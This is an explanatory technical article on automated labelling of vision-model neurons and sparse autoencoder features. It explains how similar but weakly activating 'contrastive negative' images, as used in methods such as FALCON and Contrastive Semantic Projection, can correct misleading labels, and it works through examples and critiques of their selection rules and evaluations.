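# Using similar, low-activating images to sharpen automated descriptions of vision neurons

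## Why the most activating images can give the wrong label

Automated neuron labelling uses software to write a short text description, such as "stripes" or "bathroom", for a single internal component of a neural network. Researchers want these descriptions because even a modest image model has thousands of components, and without descriptions the trained model is just a large set of numbers. The standard method is to collect the images that activate a component most strongly and describe what they have in common.

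The images that most activate a component usually have several things in common. If a component responds to cartons, and most of the cartons in the image collection have a cat sitting in them, "cat" fits the evidence almost as well as "carton". A contrastive method tries to determine which label is right by adding images that look similar to the first ones but barely activate the component, such as photographs of cats without cartons.

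### Units, activations and embeddings

A unit is any single internal component that someone wants to describe. In a convolutional network, it is usually a channel, a filter that the network slides across the image to produce a number at each position. Researchers commonly average these numbers to get the unit's activation for that image, and a higher activation means a stronger response. To learn what a unit responds to, they run a collection of images, called the probe dataset, through the model and record the unit's activation for each one. The images with the highest activations are the unit's positives.

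Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now describe sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead. An SAE is a second, smaller network whose training task is to rewrite a vector of activations $x$ from the original model as a weighted sum of directions,

$$x \approx f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + \dots + f_m v_m,$$

with nearly all of the weights $f_j$ equal to zero. Each direction $v_j$ is a feature, and $f_j$ is its activation for the image. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, trained one with 30,000 directions, of which at most 64 are active for any one image. The hope is that each direction corresponds to one recognisable thing.

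The describer is whatever turns images into a text label for the unit, whether a captioning model or a longer procedure. Many describers rely on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each outputs a vector called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on images with their captions, so that an image and its own caption end up with similar embeddings and mismatched pairs do not. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

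$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A photograph of a cat should therefore have a higher cosine similarity with the text "a cat" than with "a bridge". The same arithmetic works between two images, which makes CLIP handy for finding pictures with related content.

### Labelling from the positives alone

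The best-known automated describers from 2022 to 2024 all start from the images that activate a neuron most. They are dated now that much stronger captioning and language models exist, but their basic procedure is still common.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces MILAN, a tool that represents a unit by 15 strongly activating images, with masks that mark the active regions. A captioning model trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units then generates a phrase for what the regions share. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) presents a method that needs no such training. It uses CLIP to measure how well each candidate label (by default, the 20,000 most common English words) fits each probe image, then picks the label that best fits the 100 images that activate the unit most.

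Both tools penalize vague labels. MILAN subtracts a term for how likely people are to use a phrase regardless of the unit, and CLIP-Dissect subtracts a similar term that it estimates from the other units in the same layer. These terms lower the score of a word like "object", but they barely affect the wrong label "cat" because it is specific and fits few other units.

The third tool, Describe-and-Dissect, comes closer to a real check. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, caption the positives with one model and use a second, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to summarise what the captions share as five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures for each candidate. The team runs those pictures through the original network and chooses the label mainly by how highly its pictures rank in activation. If both "cat" and "carton"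 are among the candidates, the pictures of cats should barely activate a carton unit, and "carton" should be chosen. But the describer never receives an inactive image, and the candidates come only from captions of the positives, so if "carton" is missing from the five, testing the generated pictures cannot add it.

Oikarinen and Weng list several such mistakes from the first layer of ResNet-152, an image classifier. CLIP-Dissect labeled one unit "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. Oikarinen and Weng say "probably" because there is no ground truth for these units. Human annotators, who had also seen only image regions that activated the unit, made the "underwater" mistake too. This suggests that the problem is in the images, and that a better describer would not necessarily do better with the same ones.

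The usual human evaluation is unlikely to catch the error either. Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators compare CLIP-Dissect's labels with each unit's ten most activating images, and reported a good match for 65.5% of units on average. A carton unit with the label "cat" could easily have passed. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of test measures only recall, the share of the unit's activating inputs that the label covers. It doesn't test whether other images that fit the label also activate the unit.

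The positives may also represent only part of a unit's behaviour. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for some units in two networks. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things, "only slightly related to the description". This evidence is limited because they judged the images by eye and gave no count, and because part of the drop-off comes from the probe dataset, which has few images of any one high-level concept. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. Its top 1% is 500 images, which must include more than one class even if the unit responds selectively to a single class. Labels for colours, which appear in more images, held up better. However, these were the most interpretable units, so their labels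 should have been the most reliable.

### Cats and cartons

The carton unit is an example from Bouanani and colleagues, and an invented count shows why inactive images help. Suppose a describer receives nine activating images, all of which show cartons and eight of which also show cats. "Carton" fits only one more image than "cat", which is weak evidence when the cat is the most eye-catching thing in the picture and a captioning model may not mention the carton at all.

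We can then add nine images that do not activate the unit and score each candidate label by the share of positives it fits minus the share of negatives it fits. The table gives the scores for two such sets of negatives. The first is drawn at random from a large dataset (a bridge, a bowl of soup and so on), and the second consists of cats without cartons.

| Candidate label | Fits positives | Fits random images | Score | Fits cats without cartons | Score |
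|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0.89 | 9 of 9 | −0.11 |
| carton | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 |
| cat in a carton | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0.89 | 0 of 9 | 0.89 |

Using random images as negatives doesn't change the scores. "Cat" stays at 8/9 because few images in a general collection contain cats. When the cat images are the negatives, the score for "cat" falls to 8/9 − 9/9 = −0.11, while "carton" stays at 1.0.

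A careful describer could sometimes get the right label from the positives alone by noticing the ninth carton, the one without a cat. But Bouanani and colleagues report a real SAE feature with much the same structure, which responds to spiderwebs. The fifth most activating image shows a web with no spider, and the other top images show both. The positives-only tools still chose labels such as "spider" and "garden spider", even though images generated from those labels did not activate the feature strongly. Their contrastive method chose "spider web". They attribute this to the inactive images, which contained spiders and insects but no webs.

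### What counts as a contrastive negative

A contrastive negative is an image that is similar to a positive but activates the unit only weakly. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use such images to clean up unit labels, in a tool called FALCON. The selection rule determines how similar the image must be and how weakly it must activate the unit. Bouanani and colleagues, for instance, require an activation below the unit's average over the probe dataset.

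Without the similarity requirement, the result is a random negative, which the table shows can contribute little. The image that activates the unit least in the whole dataset is not a contrastive negative either, though the two are easy to confuse. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a framework for evaluating such labels, summarises FALCON as collecting the "least activating images" and omits its requirement that they resemble the positives. The omission matters a good deal for SAE features. At most 64 of 30,000 features are active per image, so the average feature is active on about 0.2% of images. Its activation is zero on all the others, so picking the least activating image amounts to picking almost any image at random.

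A generated negative is a synthetic image made to match a positive in everything except the unit's concept. It could fill a gap where the probe dataset has no suitable photograph, and Bouanani and colleagues suggest it as future work. But whoever makes the image has to guess the concept in order to leave it out, and the generator may include it anyway. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) had this problem in a study of the human brain's responses to images. In its pipeline, a language model writes the prompts and a vision-language model checks the results, but some negatives for "sky" still contained large areas of sky, and some for "reflection" contained water or glass.

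All of these comparisons assume that the negative shares the co-occurring content but lacks the unit's own concept. Bouanani and colleagues list this assumption among their method's limitations, and it can fail in several ways.

The negatives may not be similar enough to the activating images. A small or specialised dataset may contain no cats without cartons, which makes the comparison more like the one in the random columns of the table. The negatives may also share one confounder with the activating images but not another. If all nine cartons stood on a wooden floor and none of the negative cats did, "wooden floor" would also score 1.0.

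A negative image may also still contain the concept. If it is a photograph from the probe dataset, weak activation is the only sign that the concept is absent, and a half-hidden carton might activate the unit weakly too. A few such images need not change the label. If three of the nine negatives contained half-hidden cartons, the score for "carton" would drop from 1.0 to 0.67 and still be far ahead of the score for "cat".

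Units that respond to a combination of things are harder to label. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit that is active for patches of grass near animals but not for grass without animals. Suppose all nine positives show both and all nine negatives show animals on sand. "Animal" then scores 0, but "grass" and "grass near animals" tie at 1.0, and a method that only removes what the two sets share would wrongly leave "grass". To separate the two labels, some negatives must show grass without animals. With five negatives of animals on sand and four of empty lawns, "grass" falls to 0.56 and "animal" rises to 0.44, while "grass near animals" stays at 1.0.

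## Finding similar images that do not activate the unit

Finding contrastive negatives requires measuring how strongly each image in the probe dataset activates the unit and how similar it is to the positives. The program then selects images that are similar enough to the positives but whose activation is below a set limit. Without this limit, the search would mostly return more positives, because the images most similar to a cat in a carton are other cats in cartons.

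*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) applies the same idea to text, using similarity to find close negative sentences for SAE features in language models. For vision units, FALCON and Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), the method from Bouanani and colleagues, both cap the images' activation at the unit's mean, but they handle similarity quite differently.

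### FALCON: one pool for the whole unit

Kalibhat and colleagues mainly study the final layer of image models, where each image $j$ has a vector $h_j$ with one entry per unit. They scale every vector to length 1, so $h_{ji}$ is the activation of unit $i$ relative to the model's overall response to the image. They use the ImageNet validation set as their probe dataset.

An image counts as a positive if $h_{ji}$ is more than 16 standard deviations above the mean of all entries, over all images and units. For a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, this threshold is 0.34. Kalibhat and colleagues consider only units with more than 10 positives. These make up about 22% of the units in that model and under 1% in a ResNet-50 trained on labels.

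To find the negatives, they remove entry $i$ from every vector, which gives $h_j^{(-i)}$, and average these shortened vectors over the positives to get $m_i$. They then keep every image that satisfies both conditions:

$$h_{ji} < \varepsilon_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_j^{(-i)} \cdot m_i \ge 0.7,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the mean of $h_{ji}$ over the probe dataset. For a unit that responds to ambulances seen from the side, the resulting pool contains other vans and similar vehicles. Kalibhat and colleagues chose both limits empirically.

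The similarity calculation leaves out the target unit so that it covers everything except the unit's own concept. The effect is probably small. Suppose the positives average 0.40 on the unit and a candidate image has 0.03. The missing term in the dot product is 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012, which matters only for images very close to the 0.7 threshold. Other units in the layer may also respond to cartons, and their entries stay in the vectors, so an image without a carton still loses some similarity.

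The threshold of 0.7 is also stricter for some units than for others. The average vector $m_i$ gets shorter as the positives become more varied. With $n$ positives,

$$\lVert m_i \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{j,k} h_j^{(-i)} \cdot h_k^{(-i)},$$

which is the average dot product over all pairs of positives. No image can have a dot product with $m_i$ greater than the length of $m_i$, since its own vector has length 1 at most. If the average over pairs is below 0.49, that length is below 0.7 and no image in any dataset can qualify.

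This is a problem for units that respond to unrelated things, such as one Kalibhat and colleagues show that responds to both rockets and morel mushrooms. Suppose half of that unit's positives are nearly identical rockets, the other half are nearly identical mushrooms, and the dot product between a rocket and a mushroom is 0.2. Even an image that matched the rockets perfectly would have a dot product of only about (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 with the average, so FALCON would reject it.

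### CSP: one partner for each positive

Bouanani and colleagues start from a fixed number of top-activating images and look for a partner for each one. The partner of the positive $x_k^+$ is

$$x_k^- = \underset{x \,:\, a_i(x) < \mu_i}{\arg\max}\; \cos\big(\phi(x_k^+), \phi(x)\big),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the unit's activation, $\mu_i$ is its mean over the probe dataset and $\phi$ is the CLIP embedding. In words, the partner is the most similar image among those with below-average activation. They used 30 pairs per unit in their main labelling experiments, 9 when they showed the images to a vision-language model, and 16 for a smaller dataset of skin images. For one ResNet-101 unit that responds to scenery with several trees, the partners were more varied natural scenes, such as bare grass, mountains and snow.

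A unit that responds to both rockets and mushrooms is less of a problem when each positive image is matched with its own similar, non-activating image, because no search depends on an average of the two subjects. The rockets might be paired with hot-air balloons and the morels with other fungi.

CSP also finds a partner whenever at least one image's activation is below the mean, which is true of any unit whose activation varies. But the partner may not be very similar, because CSP uses the closest image below the mean even if its cosine similarity is only 0.3. FALCON excludes such images with a similarity threshold, so it sometimes returns none.

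One could easily combine the two by taking the nearest image and dropping the pair if the similarity is too low. But the cut-off is hard to choose because similarities are not comparable across datasets. In the skin images, the average CLIP similarity between positives and negatives was 0.96, so a cut-off of 0.7 would probably reject almost nothing.

### Which model should measure similarity?

FALCON measures similarity with the model under study, so the negatives match the positives on features that this model represents, but they may still look different to the describer. A model that relies heavily on texture could give similar vectors to a leopard and a leopard-print sofa. The describer would then pick up the difference between an animal and a piece of furniture, whether or not that difference affects the unit's activation. In early layers, where units respond to colours and simple patterns,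 similar vectors are even weaker evidence that two images contain similar objects.

CLIP similarity is closer to what people write in captions, and it works the same way for units in any layer. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that the search is limited by what CLIP fails to capture. The harm depends on what CLIP misses. If all the positives happen to be slightly blurred and CLIP embeddings barely reflect blur, most of the partners will be sharp, and blur will seem to be what activates the unit. If the embeddings barely reflect the unit's own concept, however, the search gets easier, because many of the nearest images will lack that concept.

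In the CSP experiments, CLIP was separate from the model under study for the ResNet units, but the SAE features came from CLIP models. For the skin images, Bouanani and colleagues used WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, both as the model under study and to measure similarity. Unlike FALCON, CSP does not remove the target unit's contribution, so images that contain the concept get a higher similarity and only the ceiling excludes them.

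In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) shift a positive image's vector towards a low activation and retrieve the real image nearest to the shifted vector. They set no upper limit on the retrieved image's own activation.

### What "below the mean" lets through

A typical SAE feature is active on about 0.2% of images, so its mean activation is barely above zero. Only images with practically no activation fall below that mean, but they make up nearly the whole dataset, so similarity determines which of them are selected.

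An image can contain the concept even when the unit's activation is zero. Most of the SAEs in the CSP experiments keep only the 64 strongest features and set the rest to zero. In a cluttered picture, the carton feature could rank 65th and be set to zero even though a carton is in plain view.

The SAE features in the main labelling experiments may also be less sparse than these figures suggest. Those SAEs process an image as 50 vectors, one for each of 49 patches and one for the whole image, and Bouanani and colleagues average each feature's activation over them. With 64 active features per vector, up to 3,200 of the 49,152 features (6.5%) can be active for a single image. The evaluation also covered only the 200 features with the highest mean activation, which are probably active on far more images than most. Some images with below-mean activation could still activate these features weakly.

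Convolutional channels vary much more in how many images activate them. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) describes some neurons that activate for almost all images and others that activate for only a subset. If a channel activates for nearly every image, an image below the mean usually still activates it, but less than average. A few very strong activations can also raise the mean, so well over half of the images fall below it.

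In this invented example, a carton channel has activations from 0 to 8, with a mean of 1.0. The positive image is a cat in a carton, and the dataset has four candidate images to pair with it.

| Candidate image | Similarity to the positive | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in a carton, mostly hidden by a blanket | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| Cat in a wicker basket | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Cat on a sofa | 0.80 | 0.1 |
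| Bridge | 0.35 | 0.0 |

The next table shows the effect of lowering the ceiling. The middle column follows CSP and uses the most similar image below the ceiling. The right-hand column uses every image below the ceiling with a similarity of at least 0.7, which is roughly FALCON's approach with a single positive.

| Ceiling | Nearest image | All images with similarity of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
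| 1.0 (the mean) | hidden carton | hidden carton, basket, sofa |
| 0.6 | basket | basket, sofa |
| 0.2 | sofa | sofa |
| 0.05 | bridge | none |

With the ceiling at the mean, CSP picks the worst partner, an image that contains a carton. With the ceiling at 0.6, it picks the basket image, which is probably the most useful of the four because it rules out both "cat" and "cat in a container". The sofa image rules out "cat" but leaves "container" as a possible label. At 0.05, CSP picks a bridge image, which is no better than a random negative. A ceiling that is too high affects the pool less, since only one of its three images contains a carton, but a ceiling that is too low leaves the pool empty.

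The best ceiling therefore depends on which images are available. It also depends on the probe dataset through the channel's mean activation. Adding thousands of photographs of packaging, for example, would raise the carton channel's mean, and images that had activated the channel too strongly to serve as negatives would then qualify.

For dense channels, the ceiling could be a percentile instead of the mean, such as one that allows only the least active quarter of images. This would not help much with a typical SAE feature, because nearly all of its activations are tied at zero. Neither Kalibhat and colleagues nor Bouanani and colleagues report how changing the ceiling affects the labels, so there is little evidence that the mean is a good choice.

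### When the search fails

Sometimes no image qualifies. Kalibhat and colleagues also apply FALCON to groups of units, where a negative must weakly activate every unit in the group while staying similar to the positives on the remaining units. In a figure showing several pairs of units, they mark one case "No lowly activating images". They don't give a reason, but the dataset may have contained nothing suitable, or the positives may have been too varied for any image to reach 0.7. A label for such a case has to come from the positives alone.

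If a specialised dataset had no suitable images, CSP would still return a full set of partners, and a user would have to check the similarities to notice the problem. Even high similarities do not guarantee good matches. In the skin dataset, which has about 25,000 images, a similarity of 0.96 could mean that the partners are excellent matches, or just that the embedding model gives similar vectors to nearly all close-up photographs of skin. The average similarity between randomly chosen skin images would help to distinguish these explanations, but Bouanani and colleagues do not report it.

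A negative that still contains the concept is a more worrying failure, because the selection rule makes it more likely. ImageNet has a class for cartons, so the nearest neighbours of a carton image will often be other carton images. The ceiling removes those that activate the unit as expected, which leaves the cartons that barely activated it at the top of the list. Such images can be common among the negatives even if they are rare in the dataset.

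An image can contain what a channel detects and still have a low activation because the activation is averaged over positions. Each ResNet channel in the CSP experiments outputs a 7 × 7 grid of numbers for a standard-sized image. Suppose the carton channel outputs 8 wherever there is a carton and 0 elsewhere. A carton that covers 35 of the 49 positions gives an average of 5.7, while one that covers two positions gives 0.33. The small carton would fall well under a ceiling of 1.0 even though the channel detected it. Applying the ceiling to the highest number in the grid instead of the average would exclude this image.

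FALCON has a related weakness because it scales each vector to length 1. A picture with many objects may strongly activate many units, which makes the original vector longer and each unit's scaled activation smaller. For example, a raw activation of 3 becomes 0.10 if the original vector has length 30 and 0.05 if it has length 60.

Removing every negative that contains a carton would be a mistake, because the unit may respond only to open cartons, and the describer would then need closed ones as negatives. The activation alone can't show whether the label "carton" is too broad or the unit failed to respond to one it should have. A pattern across several negatives, such as all of the cartons being closed, would be better evidence that the label is too broad.

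A negative can also share part of the concept. For an SAE feature that responds to elephants, the negatives were other animals from the same habitat. These are reasonable results for a similarity search, but CSP still chose a wrong label for the feature.

Finally, several positives can share a partner. CSP's formula doesn't prevent this, and it is especially likely when the positives are near-duplicates. If six of nine positives share one photograph of a cat on a sofa and the other three have different partners, the describer has only four distinct negatives. Anything the sofa photograph lacks, such as a wooden floor, then looks more important than it is.

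A simple fix is to use each image only once and give later positives their next-nearest candidate. These partners will be less similar, and the result will depend on the order of the positives. Bouanani and colleagues suggest diversity-aware search as future work. FALCON's pool lists each image only once, but it can still contain many near-duplicates, such as several photographs of the same van.

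## Striking out words that also describe the negatives

FALCON makes one list of words for the positives and another for the negatives, then deletes any word from the first list that also appears in the second. The remaining words, usually a handful of separate ones, are the unit's label.

### From cropped images to scored words

Kalibhat and colleagues first crop the positives, keeping only the region that GradCAM scores highest. GradCAM uses the gradient of a unit's activation to estimate how much each part of an image contributed to it. For a unit that responds to car wheels, the crop might show a wheel and very little of the car.

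FALCON then looks up existing captions for each crop in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million web images with their accompanying text. Using only the text, it compares the CLIP embedding of the crop with that of every caption and keeps the five captions with the highest cosine similarity. The caption embeddings are the same for every unit, so they need to be computed only once. Web captions are noisy, and some of the noise gets into the labels. For example, one unit's final words are "tenti pineapple", "fruit" and "tropical".

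From these captions FALCON collects the nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives. It drops common function words, anything with digits or special characters, and words on a fixed discard list, such as "photo" and "background". Each remaining word $w$ gets a Word Score,

$$\text{Word Score}(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} \max_{p}\, C^{w}_{q,p},$$

where $n$ is the number of positives and $C^{w}_{q,p}$ is the cosine similarity between crop $q$ and its caption $p$ if that caption contains $w$, and 0 if it does not. Each crop therefore contributes the similarity of its best caption with the word in it, and a word gains nothing from appearing in several captions of the same crop. FALCON keeps words that score at least 0.08.

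The formula shows how often a word must recur to pass. If it appears for a fraction $f$ of the crops, and the best captions that contain it have an average similarity of $c$, its score is $fc$, so it needs

$$f \ge \frac{0.08}{c}.$$

To pass the threshold, a word with a similarity of 0.3 must appear for 27% of the crops, and a word with a similarity of 0.4 for 20%. For a unit with 11 positives, the fewest that FALCON accepts, both percentages mean at least three crops. A word from a single crop would need a similarity of 0.88, far above the values in the published examples. The threshold therefore removes words that come from a single crop but keeps many that fit only a minority of the positives.

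### "White", "dog" and "komondor"

The main worked example is a unit that responds to komondors, large white dogs whose coats hang in cords. These are its six highest-scoring words.

| Word | Word Score | Also describes the negatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 0.37 | yes | deleted |
| dog | 0.30 | yes | deleted |
| shaggy | 0.29 | no | kept |
| coat | 0.26 | no | kept |
| komondor | 0.20 | no | kept |
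| corded | 0.16 | no | kept |

A tool that reported only the top word would label this unit "white". The breed name comes fifth because fewer captions mention it. If the captions containing each word were about as similar to their crops as those containing "white", then "dog" would have appeared for roughly 80% of the crops, "komondor" for 54% and "corded" for 43%.

FALCON captions and scores the negatives in the same way, but without cropping them, and adds the resulting words to the discard list. For the komondor unit, the negatives' captions also produce "white" and "dog", so FALCON removes both words and the label becomes "shaggy, coat, komondor, corded". For the carton unit, using images of cats without cartons as negatives would remove "cat".

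### Where deletion goes wrong

"Dog" was correct for the komondor unit but too broad. The negatives show that a dog is not enough to activate the unit, but one may still be necessary. Without the breed name, the remaining words would also describe a winter coat. "White" may have been correct too, since the procedure doesn't test whether a komondor with a dark coat would activate the unit.

Bouanani and colleagues call this approach brittle because a word can be partly relevant, but FALCON can only keep it or remove it. Suppose the threshold of 0.08 also applies to the negatives. FALCON would then remove a word that scores 0.37 on the positives and 0.08 on the negatives, but keep one that scores 0.10 and 0.07. Subtracting the negative score from the positive score would give 0.29 and 0.03, which more sensibly ranks the first word well above the second.

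The sharp cut-off also makes FALCON vulnerable to bad negatives. In the earlier example, three of nine negatives contained half-hidden cartons, but "carton" still won easily under a score that counts how many images each label fits. With FALCON, if the captions for those three images mention the carton and have a similarity of 0.3, "carton" scores 3/9 × 0.3 = 0.10 on the negatives, and FALCON deletes it even though it is the right answer. With one fewer such image, the score would be 0.067 and FALCON would keep the word.

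Deletion also depends on the exact words in the captions. If the captions for the negatives use "puppy" instead of "dog", they provide no basis for FALCON to delete "dog", and Kalibhat and colleagues describe no step that merges synonyms. Noun phrases can sometimes help. One unit's final words are "wild dog", "brown coat" and "spotted", where "wild dog" keeps the animal in the label and makes it more specific.

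FALCON crops the positives but leaves the negatives whole, so their captions also differ in what they describe. The negatives would be hard to crop, because GradCAM shows what contributed to an activation and a negative has hardly any. But a tight crop of a dog's flank may bring up captions about fur, while a photograph of the whole dog brings up captions about breeds and gardens. "Fur" can then stay in the label even if every negative contains fur. Words for large objects are easier to remove, because they are likely to appear in the captions for both positives and negatives.

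### Most units have too few positives

A shared word stands out only if a unit has enough positives, so FALCON skips units with ten or fewer. Kalibhat and colleagues say this leaves roughly 20% of the units, and their abstract puts the share that individual features can explain at less than 20%. Some of the models fall well below both figures. The average across the seven versions of ResNet-50 they tested is about 14%. The highest share is 25.63%, for a version trained with BYOL, another method that uses no labels. In the version trained on labels, only about 14 of the 2,048 units remain.

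Even the units that pass can be hard to describe. One responds strongly to mushrooms and water towers, and no short list of shared words would cover both.

Kalibhat and colleagues found that images which activate two such units at once are often much more alike. In their example, they pair the unit for rockets and morels with one that responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater coral. The images that strongly activate both show morel textures. When the coral unit is active together with a third one, the images show coral reef patterns instead. They therefore extended FALCON to groups of units, in three steps:

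1. For each image in the probe dataset, list all the units whose activation is above the threshold. Images with exactly the same list form a group.
2. Drop groups with ten images or fewer.
3. Compute the average CLIP similarity between the images in each remaining group, and keep the group if it is high enough. *CoSy* gives FALCON's cut-off as 0.8.

The word extraction then works as before, except that each crop is the overlap of the GradCAM regions for all the units in the group. For six versions of ResNet-50, this produced between 91 and 293 groups that passed the filters. Many groups contain one or two units, and some have as many as nine.

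Bouanani and colleagues object that this is a combinatorial search with settings that are highly sensitive to the model and dataset. The charge of combinatorial search seems overstated, because the published pseudocode goes through the images once and so can't produce more groups than there are images. The objection to the settings is fairer, because the activation threshold determines which units are listed for each image and therefore which groups exist.

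For neuron labelling, the bigger drawback is that a group's label does not describe its individual units. Labelling a pair of units "morels", for example, does not explain what either does alone. The negatives are also poorly suited to describing individual units, because they must activate every unit in the group only weakly. FALCON therefore excludes a photograph of a fly agaric that activates only one unit of the morel pair, even though it would help to explain what the other unit adds.

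The group labels also contain many general words. "White" and "head" are among the five most frequent words for all six models. Some of these labels may well be right, since ImageNet has many animals, but deletion clearly removes broad words less reliably than the komondor example suggests.

FALCON is awkward to compare with other tools because it labels only a small portion of units. For this reason, *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024), which tests another labelling method against MILAN on 512 units of a CLIP model, evaluates FALCON separately. *CoSy* switched off both of FALCON's filters, because the original settings left fewer than 50 units and the comparison needed a random sample. It then generated images from each label and measured how often they activated the unit more than ordinary photographs did. On a ResNet-18, FALCON's labels did about as well as chance.

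That is a bad result for anyone who wants a label for every unit. It is weaker evidence about the deletion step, because removing the filters brings in many units whose positives have little in common, and deleting words can't fix a list that had no good word in it.

### What the human raters judged

Kalibhat and colleagues ran two main studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In one, three people saw each unit's cropped positives as Group A and its negatives as Group B, and judged which of the unit's six highest-ranked words were related to Group A but not Group B.

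The results give precision and recall for the first $K$ of the six words. Precision is the share of those $K$ words that the raters accepted. Recall is the share of all accepted words that are among the first $K$. The last column below is $K/6$, the expected recall if the six words were in random order.

| First K words | Precision | Recall | Recall in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.62% | 18.72% | 16.67% |
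| 2 | 92.47% | 36.60% | 33.33% |
| 3 | 88.89% | 52.77% | 50.00% |
| 4 | 86.82% | 68.72% | 66.67% |
| 5 | 85.60% | 84.68% | 83.33% |
| 6 | 84.23% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Kalibhat and colleagues highlight the fifth row, where precision is 0.86 and recall is 0.84. The recall means very little. All the accepted words come from the same list of six, so recall must reach 100% by the end of the list, and before that it is never more than about three percentage points above what a random order would give. Recall also doesn't account for words FALCON missed, because the raters could not suggest any.

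The precision is more informative. Raters accepted 84% of the words, and they accepted the top word more often than the sixth, which suggests that the Word Score ranks words sensibly. The words that all raters accepted had an average CLIP score of 0.284, compared with 0.067 for those that all raters rejected. If these are Word Scores, many of the rejected words were below the threshold of 0.08 and should not have been on the list.

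It is unclear whether the raters picked the related words, as stated in the main text, or the unrelated ones, as stated in the caption of the results table. The scoring rule fits the caption, since it marks a word as unrelated if at least 65% of raters chose it. With three raters, at least two must then reject a word for it to count as unrelated, and a word they overlook counts as correct, which could have raised the precision.

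The other study compared FALCON with two older tools, MILAN and Network Dissection, on 115 units. Network Dissection chooses from a fixed list of concepts by comparing the active region of each image with outlines people have drawn around objects and textures. Raters again saw both groups of images and chose the label that best described Group A but not Group B.

| Tool | Share of choices |
|---|---|
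| FALCON | 86.40% |
| MILAN | 13.47% |
| Network Dissection | 0.12% |

This is a huge margin, but FALCON was built to answer this question. It had used the negatives to remove words that fit Group B, and the other two tools had never received those images. MILAN's label could describe the positives well and still lose because it also fit the negatives. FALCON also had the advantage of offering several words from a huge stock of captions, while Network Dissection is limited to its list.

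The question is fair, but the raters judged whether words fitted two sets of pictures that FALCON had already used. Nobody checked whether new pictures of, say, corded coats would activate the unit.

Kalibhat and colleagues report no test, in the main text or the appendix, in which raters compare FALCON's labels with and without the negatives, so there is no evidence that isolates the benefit of deleting words. The appendix does have evidence about which captions the words should come from. In a comparison on 91 units, raters chose the LAION captions 58.12% of the time and captions generated by BLIP-2, a captioning model, 41.8% of the time.

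### Searching for an expression that separates the two sets

Concept induction avoids some of the problems with deletion by judging each label on the positive and negative images together. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) apply it to the 64 units in a late layer of a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They search a hierarchy of about two million concepts from Wikipedia for an expression that fits the positives and excludes the negatives.

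The search uses the lists of objects that people wrote for each picture in the ADE20K dataset, not the pictures themselves. It links an object to a concept if their names are identical. An expression can be a single concept, such as "skyscraper", or a combination, such as "footboard and chain", which fits only images that contain both. A broad concept can therefore stay in the label as part of a narrower expression. In principle, the search could return "grass and animal" for a unit that activates only when both are present, even if many negatives contain one of them. The drawback is that the search depends on human annotations, which here cover objects but not colours, shapes or positions.

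Activation alone decides which images go into each set. The positives reach at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation, the negatives reach at most 20%, and the search ignores everything in between. One unit has a maximum of 10.90, so its positives start at 8.72 and its negatives end at 2.18. The search ranks expressions by their coverage,

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : E \text{ fits } p\}| + |\{n \in N : E \text{ does not fit } n\}|}{|P \cup N|},$$

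where $P$ is the set of positives and $N$ the set of negatives. This is the share of images that the expression puts on the correct side. The best expression for the unit above was "cross walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

Every unit that activated at all got a coverage above 0.96, but this may only reflect the sizes of the two sets. If a unit has 10 positives and 990 negatives, an expression that fits no image gets all the negatives right and scores 0.99. Expressions that name rare objects therefore score well even if those objects have nothing to do with the unit.

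Dalal and colleagues tested the labels on new images by searching Google Images for each one. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the resulting pictures activated the unit, and only 20 labels passed. High coverage did not guarantee that a label would pass. The label "plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, yet only 3.75% of its pictures activated the unit, about the same share as for pictures of other things. A statistical test on held-out pictures then supported 19 of the 20 confirmed labels.

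The figures for confirmed labels need some caution. For the crosswalk unit, 91.49% of the held-out crosswalk pictures supposedly reached an activation of at least 8.72. That would put their mean at 7.98 or higher, assuming no negative activations, but the reported mean is 4.17. The count may include every picture with an activation above zero, which would make "confirmed" a much weaker standard than it sounds. The difference in means is still large, at 4.17 for crosswalk pictures and 0.67 for the others, and the statistical test does not depend on the cut-off because it compares activations directly.

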